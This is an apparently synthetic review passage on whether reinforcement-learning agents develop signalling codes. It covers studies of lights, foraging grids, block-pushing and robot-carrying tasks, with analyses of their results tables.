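| Reconstructing their own view | 0.984 | 0.348 | 103.5 |

One cluster of messages in the door task corresponded to the red door being open, and the second agent's behaviour became much less random once its partner had opened the door. When Lin and colleagues also trained the messages by reward, performance fell in two of the tasks and stayed about the same in the third.

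These messages are cues, because an agent would send the same ones if nobody listened. The method works because a receiver can learn from messages that vary consistently with the sender's view, even while both agents are still learning to act. It assumes that all the agents use the same network design and are fully cooperative, and it doesn't let them choose what to mention.

### Where separate learners stand now

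Researchers still rarely rely on separate learners and task reward alone to start a code. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, note that most systems still use centralised training. Their own system does too, and it adds a term that favours messages from which a network can predict the agents' next observations. This is close to the idea of Lin and colleagues. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) reports that learned codes "frequently fail to arise at all". It cites a 2025 comparison by Hill and colleagues in which a hand-designed sender did far better than a learned one.

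Theory has a similar gap. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) points out that the usual learning dynamics have many possible end points and no guarantee of reaching the best one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) adds that agents with a useless channel have converged on babbling, which is an equilibrium, so they need something that selects a different equilibrium, not a better optimiser. The bonuses of Eccles and colleagues do this by making babbling unattractive without specifying a code.

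Some work makes messages independent of reward, including *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In the captioning game of *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026), two agents see different versions of the same image and exchange descriptions of it. Each agent accepts or rejects its partner's description based on how likely it is, given what the agent itself sees. This is closer to observational learning than to learning from a shared task.

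### When interests partly conflict

All these remedies were built for agents that want the same outcome. *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* warns that agents with separate goals may also deceive each other, or benefit from others' signals without sending any. Conflicting goals also limit how much a code can convey. Suppose an agent is equally likely to need any amount of water between 0 and 1, and always wants 0.1 more than it needs. A partner that wants to give exactly the right amount can't trust a precise request. Their most informative code has two signals, one for needs below 0.3 and one for needs above it. If the agent wants at least 0.25 more than it needs, only babbling is possible, meaning the signals carry no information.

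Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025), in *Maynard Smith revisited*, tested reward learners on a well-known model of honest begging, the Sir Philip Sidney game. One agent, the donor, has water, and only the other, the beneficiary, knows whether it is thirsty. Giving the water away lowers the donor's chance of survival from 1 to U. A beneficiary that gets the water survives. Without it, a thirsty beneficiary dies and one that isn't thirsty survives with probability V. Begging reduces the beneficiary's chance of survival by a fraction c. Each agent's reward is its own chance of survival plus r times the other's, where r is how closely they are related.

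The agents were Q-learners that played 500 rounds, and the researchers ran each setting 1,000 times. The table lists the most common outcomes and the donor's best act in each state, which follows from the payoffs.

| r | U | V | Donor's best act if the other is thirsty | Donor's best act if it isn't | What the donor learned most often | Beneficiary learned never to beg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
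| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Keep | Keep | Always keep (97.1% of runs) | 83.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Give | Give | Always give (94.6%) | 46.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.75 | Give | Give | Always give (48.2%) | 82.4% |

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game gives no incentive for honest signalling, and that the donor usually ends up giving or keeping without being asked. The first claim goes too far, because in all three settings the donor's best choice is the same whether or not the beneficiary is thirsty, so a signal about thirst is useless. The beneficiary was also either always thirsty or never thirsty in the runs, so it had nothing to report. The paper's general argument compares begging with silence while assuming the donor acts the same either way, but begging can help the beneficiary only by changing what the donor does.

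Other values make honest begging worthwhile. Let r be 0.5, U 0.7, V 0.6 and c 0.3, with the beneficiary thirsty one round in five. If the donor gives only when asked, a thirsty beneficiary earns 1.05 by begging and 0.5 by keeping quiet. One that isn't thirsty earns 1.05 by begging and 1.1 by keeping quiet, so it has no reason to lie. The donor also does best to give when asked and keep the water otherwise. Without signals, the donor's best plan is always to keep the water, and both agents earn less on average that way. But the donor's average is only 1.25 with signals against 1.24 without, and a learner that explores at random could easily miss so small a gain. The study is therefore good evidence that reward learners give up signals they don't need, but it doesn't tell us much about whether they can find honest signals when those would help.

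### How much the remedies concede

Reward alone can start a code, but the critics and the engineers who built the remedies agree that it is unreliable. Three separate learners solved the prisoners' riddle, and more than a quarter of the unaided pairs in Treasure Hunt found useful messages.

Gradients through the channel, access to the partner's reward and a reward based on the partner's estimate depart furthest from learning without help, because they give the sender information from inside the partner. Blythe and Fisch's objection to feedback therefore applies here too, though less strongly where the partner's reaction is visible anyway. People can see a listener frown or hesitate, and a sender could learn from such cues without access to the listener's mind.

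The bonuses of Eccles and colleagues give agents less help. They encourage agents to vary their messages or respond to them, but the task determines what the messages mean. Evolution could favour such tendencies, as it did in Oliphant's simulations, although in the bonus experiments a programmer chose them and also decided which outputs count as messages. Like imitating a sound to which the partner already responds, the bonuses give agents a reason to develop one half of the code, sending or responding, before the other half exists.

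Lin and colleagues' results are the hardest to explain on the reward view, because their agents' messages worked better when reward did not shape them. Even in that work, reward taught the receiver how to act on a message that the red door was open. In all but the smallest tasks, the evidence suggests that reward explains why agents respond to messages and which meanings survive, but that the first informative message usually comes from something else.

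## Do agents given physical tasks come to signal?

Agents that lift, push or collect objects can often succeed without signalling, and their messages can be informative even if no partner responds to them. To find out whether they signal, a researcher has to interfere with the communication channel and see whether the agents' behaviour and reward change.

The wiping task shows what we can learn from each kind of interference. Agent A finishes at time 1, 2 or 3 and then calls. Agent B earns 4 − t for setting down the plates at time t but loses 2 if it goes too early. Suppose B has learned to go when it hears the call and to stay in the kitchen otherwise.

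| What the researcher does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Leaves the calls alone | 2 |
| Silences the calls after the agents have learned | 0 |
| Replaces each call with one from another round | 0.44 |
| Trains a new pair without calls | 1 |

The fall from 2 to 0 shows that B depends on the calls, but it overstates how much they help, since a pair trained without calls would earn 1. Scrambling the calls is a fairer test of whether B uses the information in them, because B still hears the sounds it is used to. Training a new pair without calls shows how much the calls add, unless that pair learns badly for some other reason. The experiments below rely mostly on this last comparison.

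### Two agents with lights

By the early 1990s, two robots called Ernie and Bert had developed their own codes through reinforcement learning, in a task they could coordinate only by communicating. By contrast, in *Specialization in multi-agent systems through learning* (Murciano, Millán and Zamora, 1997), a team of identical agents with no way to communicate learned to cooperate on a complex gathering task by specialising. Their performance became optimal or nearly optimal, even when the environment changed.

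*Learning how, what, and whether to communicate* (Sato, Uchibe and Doya, 2008) describes the game already mentioned, in which two agents with lights learn to avoid collisions. The track has four squares, two in each agent's territory, and the agents cannot pass each other. At each step, both move one square forwards or backwards. An agent earns 1 for entering the other's territory and loses 1 for hitting the other agent or a wall. The difficulty comes when they face each other in the middle. If both step forward, they collide. If one steps forward and the other steps back, only the first earns a reward.

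The fuller account of the experiment, *Emergence of Communication and Cooperative Behavior by Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compares four types of agent. All can see where both agents stand. One type also remembers its own last move, one has a light that its partner can see, and one has both. Each agent learned separately by Q-learning. In the main experiment, in every run without lights, one agent entered the other's territory every second step, while the other kept backing away and earned nothing. Agents with lights learned various ways of taking turns, and those that also had a memory found the best pattern more often.

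In an episode of 10,000 steps, a dominant agent can earn up to 5,000 while its partner earns nothing. Two agents that take turns perfectly earn 2,500 each. The lights therefore changed how the reward was split but did not increase the total, so they would not have helped a team with one shared reward.

The pairs used their lights in different ways. In some, each agent's light showed which way it was about to move, and the behaviour fits reading the light as either "I am coming forward" or "step back". In other pairs, both lights being on meant, for example, that both agents would move east next, so each agent was sender and receiver at once. Only agents with a memory took separate sender and receiver roles. In one such pair, the western agent followed the eastern agent's light and never used its own, while the eastern agent relied on its memory of its last move.

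Another pair took turns perfectly without signalling. Whenever they met in the middle, one light was on and the other was off, so the lights carried no information and both agents relied on memory. After a random move disrupted their routine, they sometimes went back to one-way signalling for a while before taking turns without signals again. Pairs that did not signal took longer to recover from disturbances.

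Agents with memory but no lights could learn to take turns if they gave enough weight to future rewards, although a random move easily broke the pattern. The lights therefore made turn-taking more likely and more stable. The study is good evidence that agents learning separately from rewards can come to use a spare light as a signal, but it is weaker evidence about harder tasks, because both agents saw everything on the track and only had to settle whose turn it was.

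Evolution can also produce signalling. In *Evolution of Signaling in a Multi-Robot System*, groups of robots evolved to signal during a categorization task, although the researchers did not select groups for signalling.

### Pushing a block to a hidden goal

Two agents pushing a block together have a parallel task, and they have more to communicate if only one of them knows where the block should go. *Learning complementary action with differences in goal knowledge* (Karnowski and Hutchins, 2013) simulates this case. At each step, each agent chooses a force and an angle, and the block moves by the sum of the two pushes. The goal is either to the left or to the right. Both agents can see how far left or right the block is, but only agent 1 knows the goal. Both learn by Q-learning. Agent 1's reward falls as the block strays from the path to the goal. Agent 2 doesn't know which of the two paths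 is right, so its reward depends on the block's distance from the nearer one.

In one condition, agent 1 could also make one of two sounds, which agent 2 heard at the next step. Over 5,000 trials, averaged across 100 runs, these pairs learned to keep the block closer to the path than pairs without sounds. They also did better than pairs in which both agents knew the goal. Pairs did better still if agent 2 estimated the goal from the block's movements.

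It isn't clear that the sounds worked as signals. Two sounds are enough to name two goals, but Karnowski and Hutchins did not analyse what the sounds meant or silence them after the agents had learned. Naming the goal can't fully explain the result, since it would only tell agent 2 what both agents already knew in the other condition. The sounds may also have helped agent 2 anticipate its partner's pushes, or the difference in rewards may have mattered.

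Karnowski and Hutchins measured how well the block's position predicted agent 2's choice of angle, and this link grew stronger in the conditions with sounds. The measure doesn't involve the sounds themselves, though, so it can't show that agent 2 responded to them. When they added a random noise that agent 2 also heard, the link followed the same trend but took longer to develop. This fits, but doesn't prove, the idea that agent 2 was learning which of the two sounds to use. The researchers left how agents discover that a sound is informative to future work. The pairs with sounds probably signaled, but the experiment doesn't establish that they did.

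In a better-known demonstration from 2017, Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel placed agents in a simulated physical world. OpenAI's *Learning to communicate* describes how the agents earned rewards for goals they could best achieve by communicating, and developed a shared language "due to careful experiment design". That design helped the agents considerably. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues point out that all the agents shared a single network, and that corrections reached it directly through the simulated environment. The agents also did not have to coordinate their actions to reach a shared goal. The work is historically important, but it is weak evidence about what separate agents can learn from reward.

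### Foraging together

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues removed most of this help in their Foraging Games, the two grid games with joint pick-ups, by having each agent learn separately. At every step, an agent chooses a move and sends one of four symbols, which its partner receives at the next step. Both agents earn 1 plus a bonus for speed if they succeed and lose 1 if they fail.

In the first game, the agents must find out which of two items has the higher score and pick it up at the same moment. They have ten steps, and the bonus is the fraction of steps they don't use. Two agents that always trained together succeeded in 98.7 per cent of test episodes, which used scores that had not come up in training.

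To check that the messages mattered, the researchers trained new agents without them. They compared the two groups only on episodes in which both scores were high, between 160 and 240 out of 250, because an agent that sees an extreme score can guess without a message whether its item is the better one.

| Agents see each other | Agents exchange messages | Success rate | Average steps when successful |
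|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 85% | About 6 |
| Yes | No | 60% | About 6 |
| No | No | 40% | About 5 |

Messages more than doubled the success rate of agents that could not see each other. Agents that could see each other did better than those with neither sight nor messages, so a partner's movements also served as cues. However, Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues did not test whether agents moved in a particular way to inform a partner, so these movements may not have become signals.

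The speed bonus penalises messages that take time, but the penalty was too small to matter. A success in five steps earns 1.5 and one in six earns 1.4. On the episodes with two high scores, agents that could neither exchange messages nor see each other earned about 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 = 0 on average, while agents with messages earned about 0.85 × 1.4 − 0.15 = 1.04.

These agents developed a code without any special remedy, perhaps because messages from only one agent already raise the reward. Suppose that all scores are equally likely and each agent goes straight to one item. Without messages, even the best plan succeeds only half the time. For example, each agent could go to its own item if that item's score is above the middle of the range and to the other item if it is below, which works only when one score is high and the other is low. If one agent chooses the item using only its own score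 and tells its partner, they succeed three-quarters of the time. If they can compare scores, they can always succeed. In the joint table lift, by contrast, calls from only one agent added nothing.

### Picking up items in order

In the second game, the agents cannot move for the first six steps. Two items appear at different times during those steps, and each agent sees one of them appear. The agents must then pick up the earlier item together, followed by the later one. Their messages get through only when they stand on neighbouring squares, so they have to remember what they saw until they meet.

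Three agents that trained in changing pairs succeeded in 97.5 per cent of episodes. The researchers also trained a simple statistical classifier on the agents' messages, and it identified the position and time of appearance of an item an agent had seen more often than chance. In the first game, it could do the same for the items' positions and scores. The messages were informative in both games, but the researchers ran the comparison without messages only in the first.

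Without that comparison, the messages' contribution in the second game is harder to judge. Agents have twenty steps, which is enough in principle to coordinate by timing instead of messages. Each agent could go to the item it saw and wait there, staying longer if the item had appeared earlier. The agent with the later item would give up first and join its partner at the earlier one. The agents may also have used the channel without relying on the symbols. A message gets through only if the partner is close, so an agent that receives one can infer something about where its partner is. Scrambling the symbols while leaving their timing unchanged would have tested this.

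The two games also aren't a clean comparison of a parallel task and a serial one. The agents have to do every pick-up together, so neither has to learn that the other has finished a step of its own. In both games the agents also have to compare two numbers, which are scores in the first game and times in the second. If agents go straight to an item, the best success rates in the second game are 60 per cent without messages, 80 per cent if one agent decides from its own item and tells the other, and 100 per cent if they compare times. These are close to the 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the first game, so the pressure to signal is similar.

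The games differed most clearly in how well the learned behaviour held up when the grid changed. The researchers trained agents on a five-by-five grid, then tested them on larger grids or with obstacles in the middle.

| Test | Success in picking the higher score | Success in picking in order |
|---|---|---|
| Original grid | 96% | 97% |
| Six-by-six grid | 93% | 50% |
| Seven-by-seven grid | 64% | 18% |
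| One obstacle | 53% | 28% |
| Two obstacles | 28% | 6% |

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues suggest that performance drops more in the second game because agents must meet at the right time and place before they can communicate. The figures don't show whether the code itself failed, because agents may instead get lost in an unfamiliar space.

### Codes that only a partner understands

Two agents can coordinate well while using different codes. When Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues paired an agent from the first game with a copy of itself, its success rate fell from 98.7 per cent with its usual partner to 6.5 per cent. Each agent had learned to understand its partner's messages but not its own. The two partners' messages in the same situations had a similarity of only 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

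Sometimes training agents with copies of themselves solved this problem. They then succeeded in 96.8 per cent of episodes both with a copy and with their partner, and the similarity of their messages rose to 0.60. Adding a third agent and training in changing pairs worked almost as well. These agents succeeded in 94.4 per cent of episodes with a copy, even though they had never trained with one.

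Some of the failure may have come from the agents' roles rather than their code. If one agent in a pair always reports and the other always decides, two copies of the reporting agent will also fail. Sato, Uchibe and Doya found a similar division of roles in some of their pairs. Either way, a pair's high score does not show that either agent could use the code with a new partner.

The researchers also arranged fifteen agents in a ring, where each trained only with its two neighbours and sometimes with a copy of itself. Both the similarity of two agents' messages and their success rate together declined gradually with distance. Agents that had never trained together could partly understand each other because a chain of shared partners connected them. When agents did not train with copies of themselves, an agent's messages could be more similar to a distant agent's than to a neighbour's.

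Vocabulary size mattered much less. Agents succeeded with their partners in about 97 or 98 per cent of episodes whether they had 4, 8, 16 or 32 symbols. The main pressures were that each agent lacked information its partner had, could not get it by watching, and had to deal with more than one partner for its code to work more widely.

### Waiting instead of signalling

*Learning and Measuring Specialization in Collaborative Swarm Systems* (Li, Martinoli and Abu-Mostafa, 2004) compares a serial and a parallel version of the same task more directly, but with robots that could not signal. Simulated robots wander an arena and pull sticks out of the ground. In the serial version the sticks are long, so several robots have to grip the same stick one after another. In the parallel version the sticks are heavy, so several have to grip the same stick at once. The robots learn only how long to hold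 a stick before giving up.

Holding a stick longer makes it more likely that help will arrive, but it keeps the robot from helping elsewhere. The robots get information about each other only from cues. In the original two-robot task, for example, a robot can tell that another is already holding a stick because its own arm rises more slowly.

There are sixteen sticks, and each needs four grips. In the serial version, teams of up to sixteen robots can get stuck, with each robot holding a different stick and waiting for help. In the parallel version, teams of up to 48 can get stuck, with three robots at every stick.

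Li and colleagues expected robots in the parallel version to specialise more, with some waiting a long time and others only briefly. This happened only in teams of about eighteen or more whose robots all learned from the team's overall performance. Robots in smaller teams all learned to wait about 300 seconds. In the serial version, teams with fewer than sixteen robots did better when their robots' waiting times differed.

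The best reward also depended on the task. In the serial version, robots did better with team rewards than with individual rewards, because under individual rewards a robot was rewarded for passing on a stick even if nobody ever pulled it out. In the parallel version, small teams did better with individual rewards, which helped robots settle into different roles.

The study is good evidence that the order of a task changes what robots learn to do, even when the robots and the arena stay the same. It can't show which version would lead to more signalling. A call for help could be useful in both versions, since it might save a robot from waiting in vain, but the simulated robots had no way to make one.

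### Agents that can feel each other through a load

In September 2026, *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* reported a more demanding test, with three simulated tasks that differ in how strongly the agents' bodies affect each other.

- *No contact.* A drone can see which of four areas contains a goal, and a vehicle on the ground has to drive there.
- *Contact through a loose bar.* Two robot arms have to lift a bar and carry it to one of four targets, but only one arm knows which. The other arm can't see the bar or its partner's hand.
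- *Contact through fixed handles.* Two humanoid robots carry a box to one of four places, but only one of them knows which.

In each task, the informed agent can send one of four symbols at every step, just enough to name the target. The researchers compared a learned sender with a scripted one that always names the target correctly, though its receiver still has to learn how to respond. They also tested agents that could not send messages and agents with an unlimited channel. Each result below is the average success rate over 25 runs.

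| Task | No messages | Learned messages | Scripted messages | Unlimited channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and vehicle | 0% | 98.3% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Two arms and a bar | 49.4% | 56.2% | 93.6% | 98.4% |
| Two humanoids and a box | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The silent vehicle's 0 per cent success rate makes the messages look more valuable than they are, because without messages the vehicle learned to stand still. A fairer comparison is a simple program that drove to one of the four areas without any messages, which succeeded 24 per cent of the time. The learned messages raised the success rate 74 percentage points above that.

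The humanoids didn't need messages because, the researchers explain, each robot can sense from its own body where its partner is pulling the box. The pull is like the tilt of the table in the opening example. If the informed robot simply walks towards the target, the pull is a cue. The result doesn't show whether the pull also becomes a signal. Since the silent pairs almost always succeeded, the experiment could not have detected any benefit from messages.

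The two arms are the hardest case for learning. The scripted sender shows that four symbols are enough, but the learned sender did only slightly better than no signal, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Results varied widely between runs, and many pairs did either well or badly. Some silent pairs also succeeded, perhaps because the uninformed arm could sense how its own hand moved with the bar.

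The main learned sender builds on the method of Foerster and colleagues that passes corrections back through the channel. Other senders, which learned their messages from reward, succeeded 69.1 per cent of the time, about 20 points above silence but 24.5 points below the scripted sender. A shared critic, which estimates future reward from both agents' information during training, did not help the main sender.

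To find out what was missing, the researchers took agents that had trained with the scripted sender and gave them a new sender that had to learn its messages, so the receiver already knew how to use messages. The success rate rose from 56.2 to 85.7 per cent. Of the 25 runs, 16 improved, 2 got worse and 7 stayed the same. The researchers conclude that the channel can carry a good code and that agents can keep one but have trouble finding it.

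This result fits the idea that one half of a code helps the other half develop, but it doesn't isolate that effect, because the agents also inherited their skill at moving the bar and trained for twice as many steps in total. Training the first stage without messages and then adding the sender would help separate the effect of a ready listener from the effect of practice.

*Emergence, Not Bandwidth* also leaves open whether the remedies from the previous section would have worked with the two arms. The bonuses of Eccles and colleagues and the reconstruction method of Lin and colleagues both reached about 93 per cent on the drone task, but the paper reports no results for them with the arms. The claim that physical contact determines how useful messages are is uncertain, because the three tasks differ in their robots and goals as well as in contact. The paper includes no test of the arms with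 the bar visible, which would have changed only that one source of information.

### What the learned messages were about

The same researchers also proved that when a sender can send very little, its best message depends on what would change the receiver's choice, not on everything the sender sees. In a small example, the best code earns 1, silence earns 0.8, and the code that best reproduces the sender's view earns about 0.906, so it misses 47 per cent of what communication could add. The figure depends on the example, but it suggests why messages that describe a sender's view may help agents start a code without being the best code in the end.

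The drone's learned messages revealed the area containing the goal and the direction the vehicle had to steer about equally well. They also revealed a little about the vehicle's distance from the goal, whereas the scripted messages only named one of the four areas.

This may be one reason why drones and vehicles from different runs couldn't communicate. Pairs trained together succeeded in 98 per cent of episodes, but pairing each drone with the vehicles from all the other runs, 600 combinations, reduced the average to 14.4 per cent. Even the best translation between codes, made by matching up their symbols, left at least 77 per cent of the loss. A vehicle that followed messages from a drone in another run did worse than the program that drove to one area without using messages.
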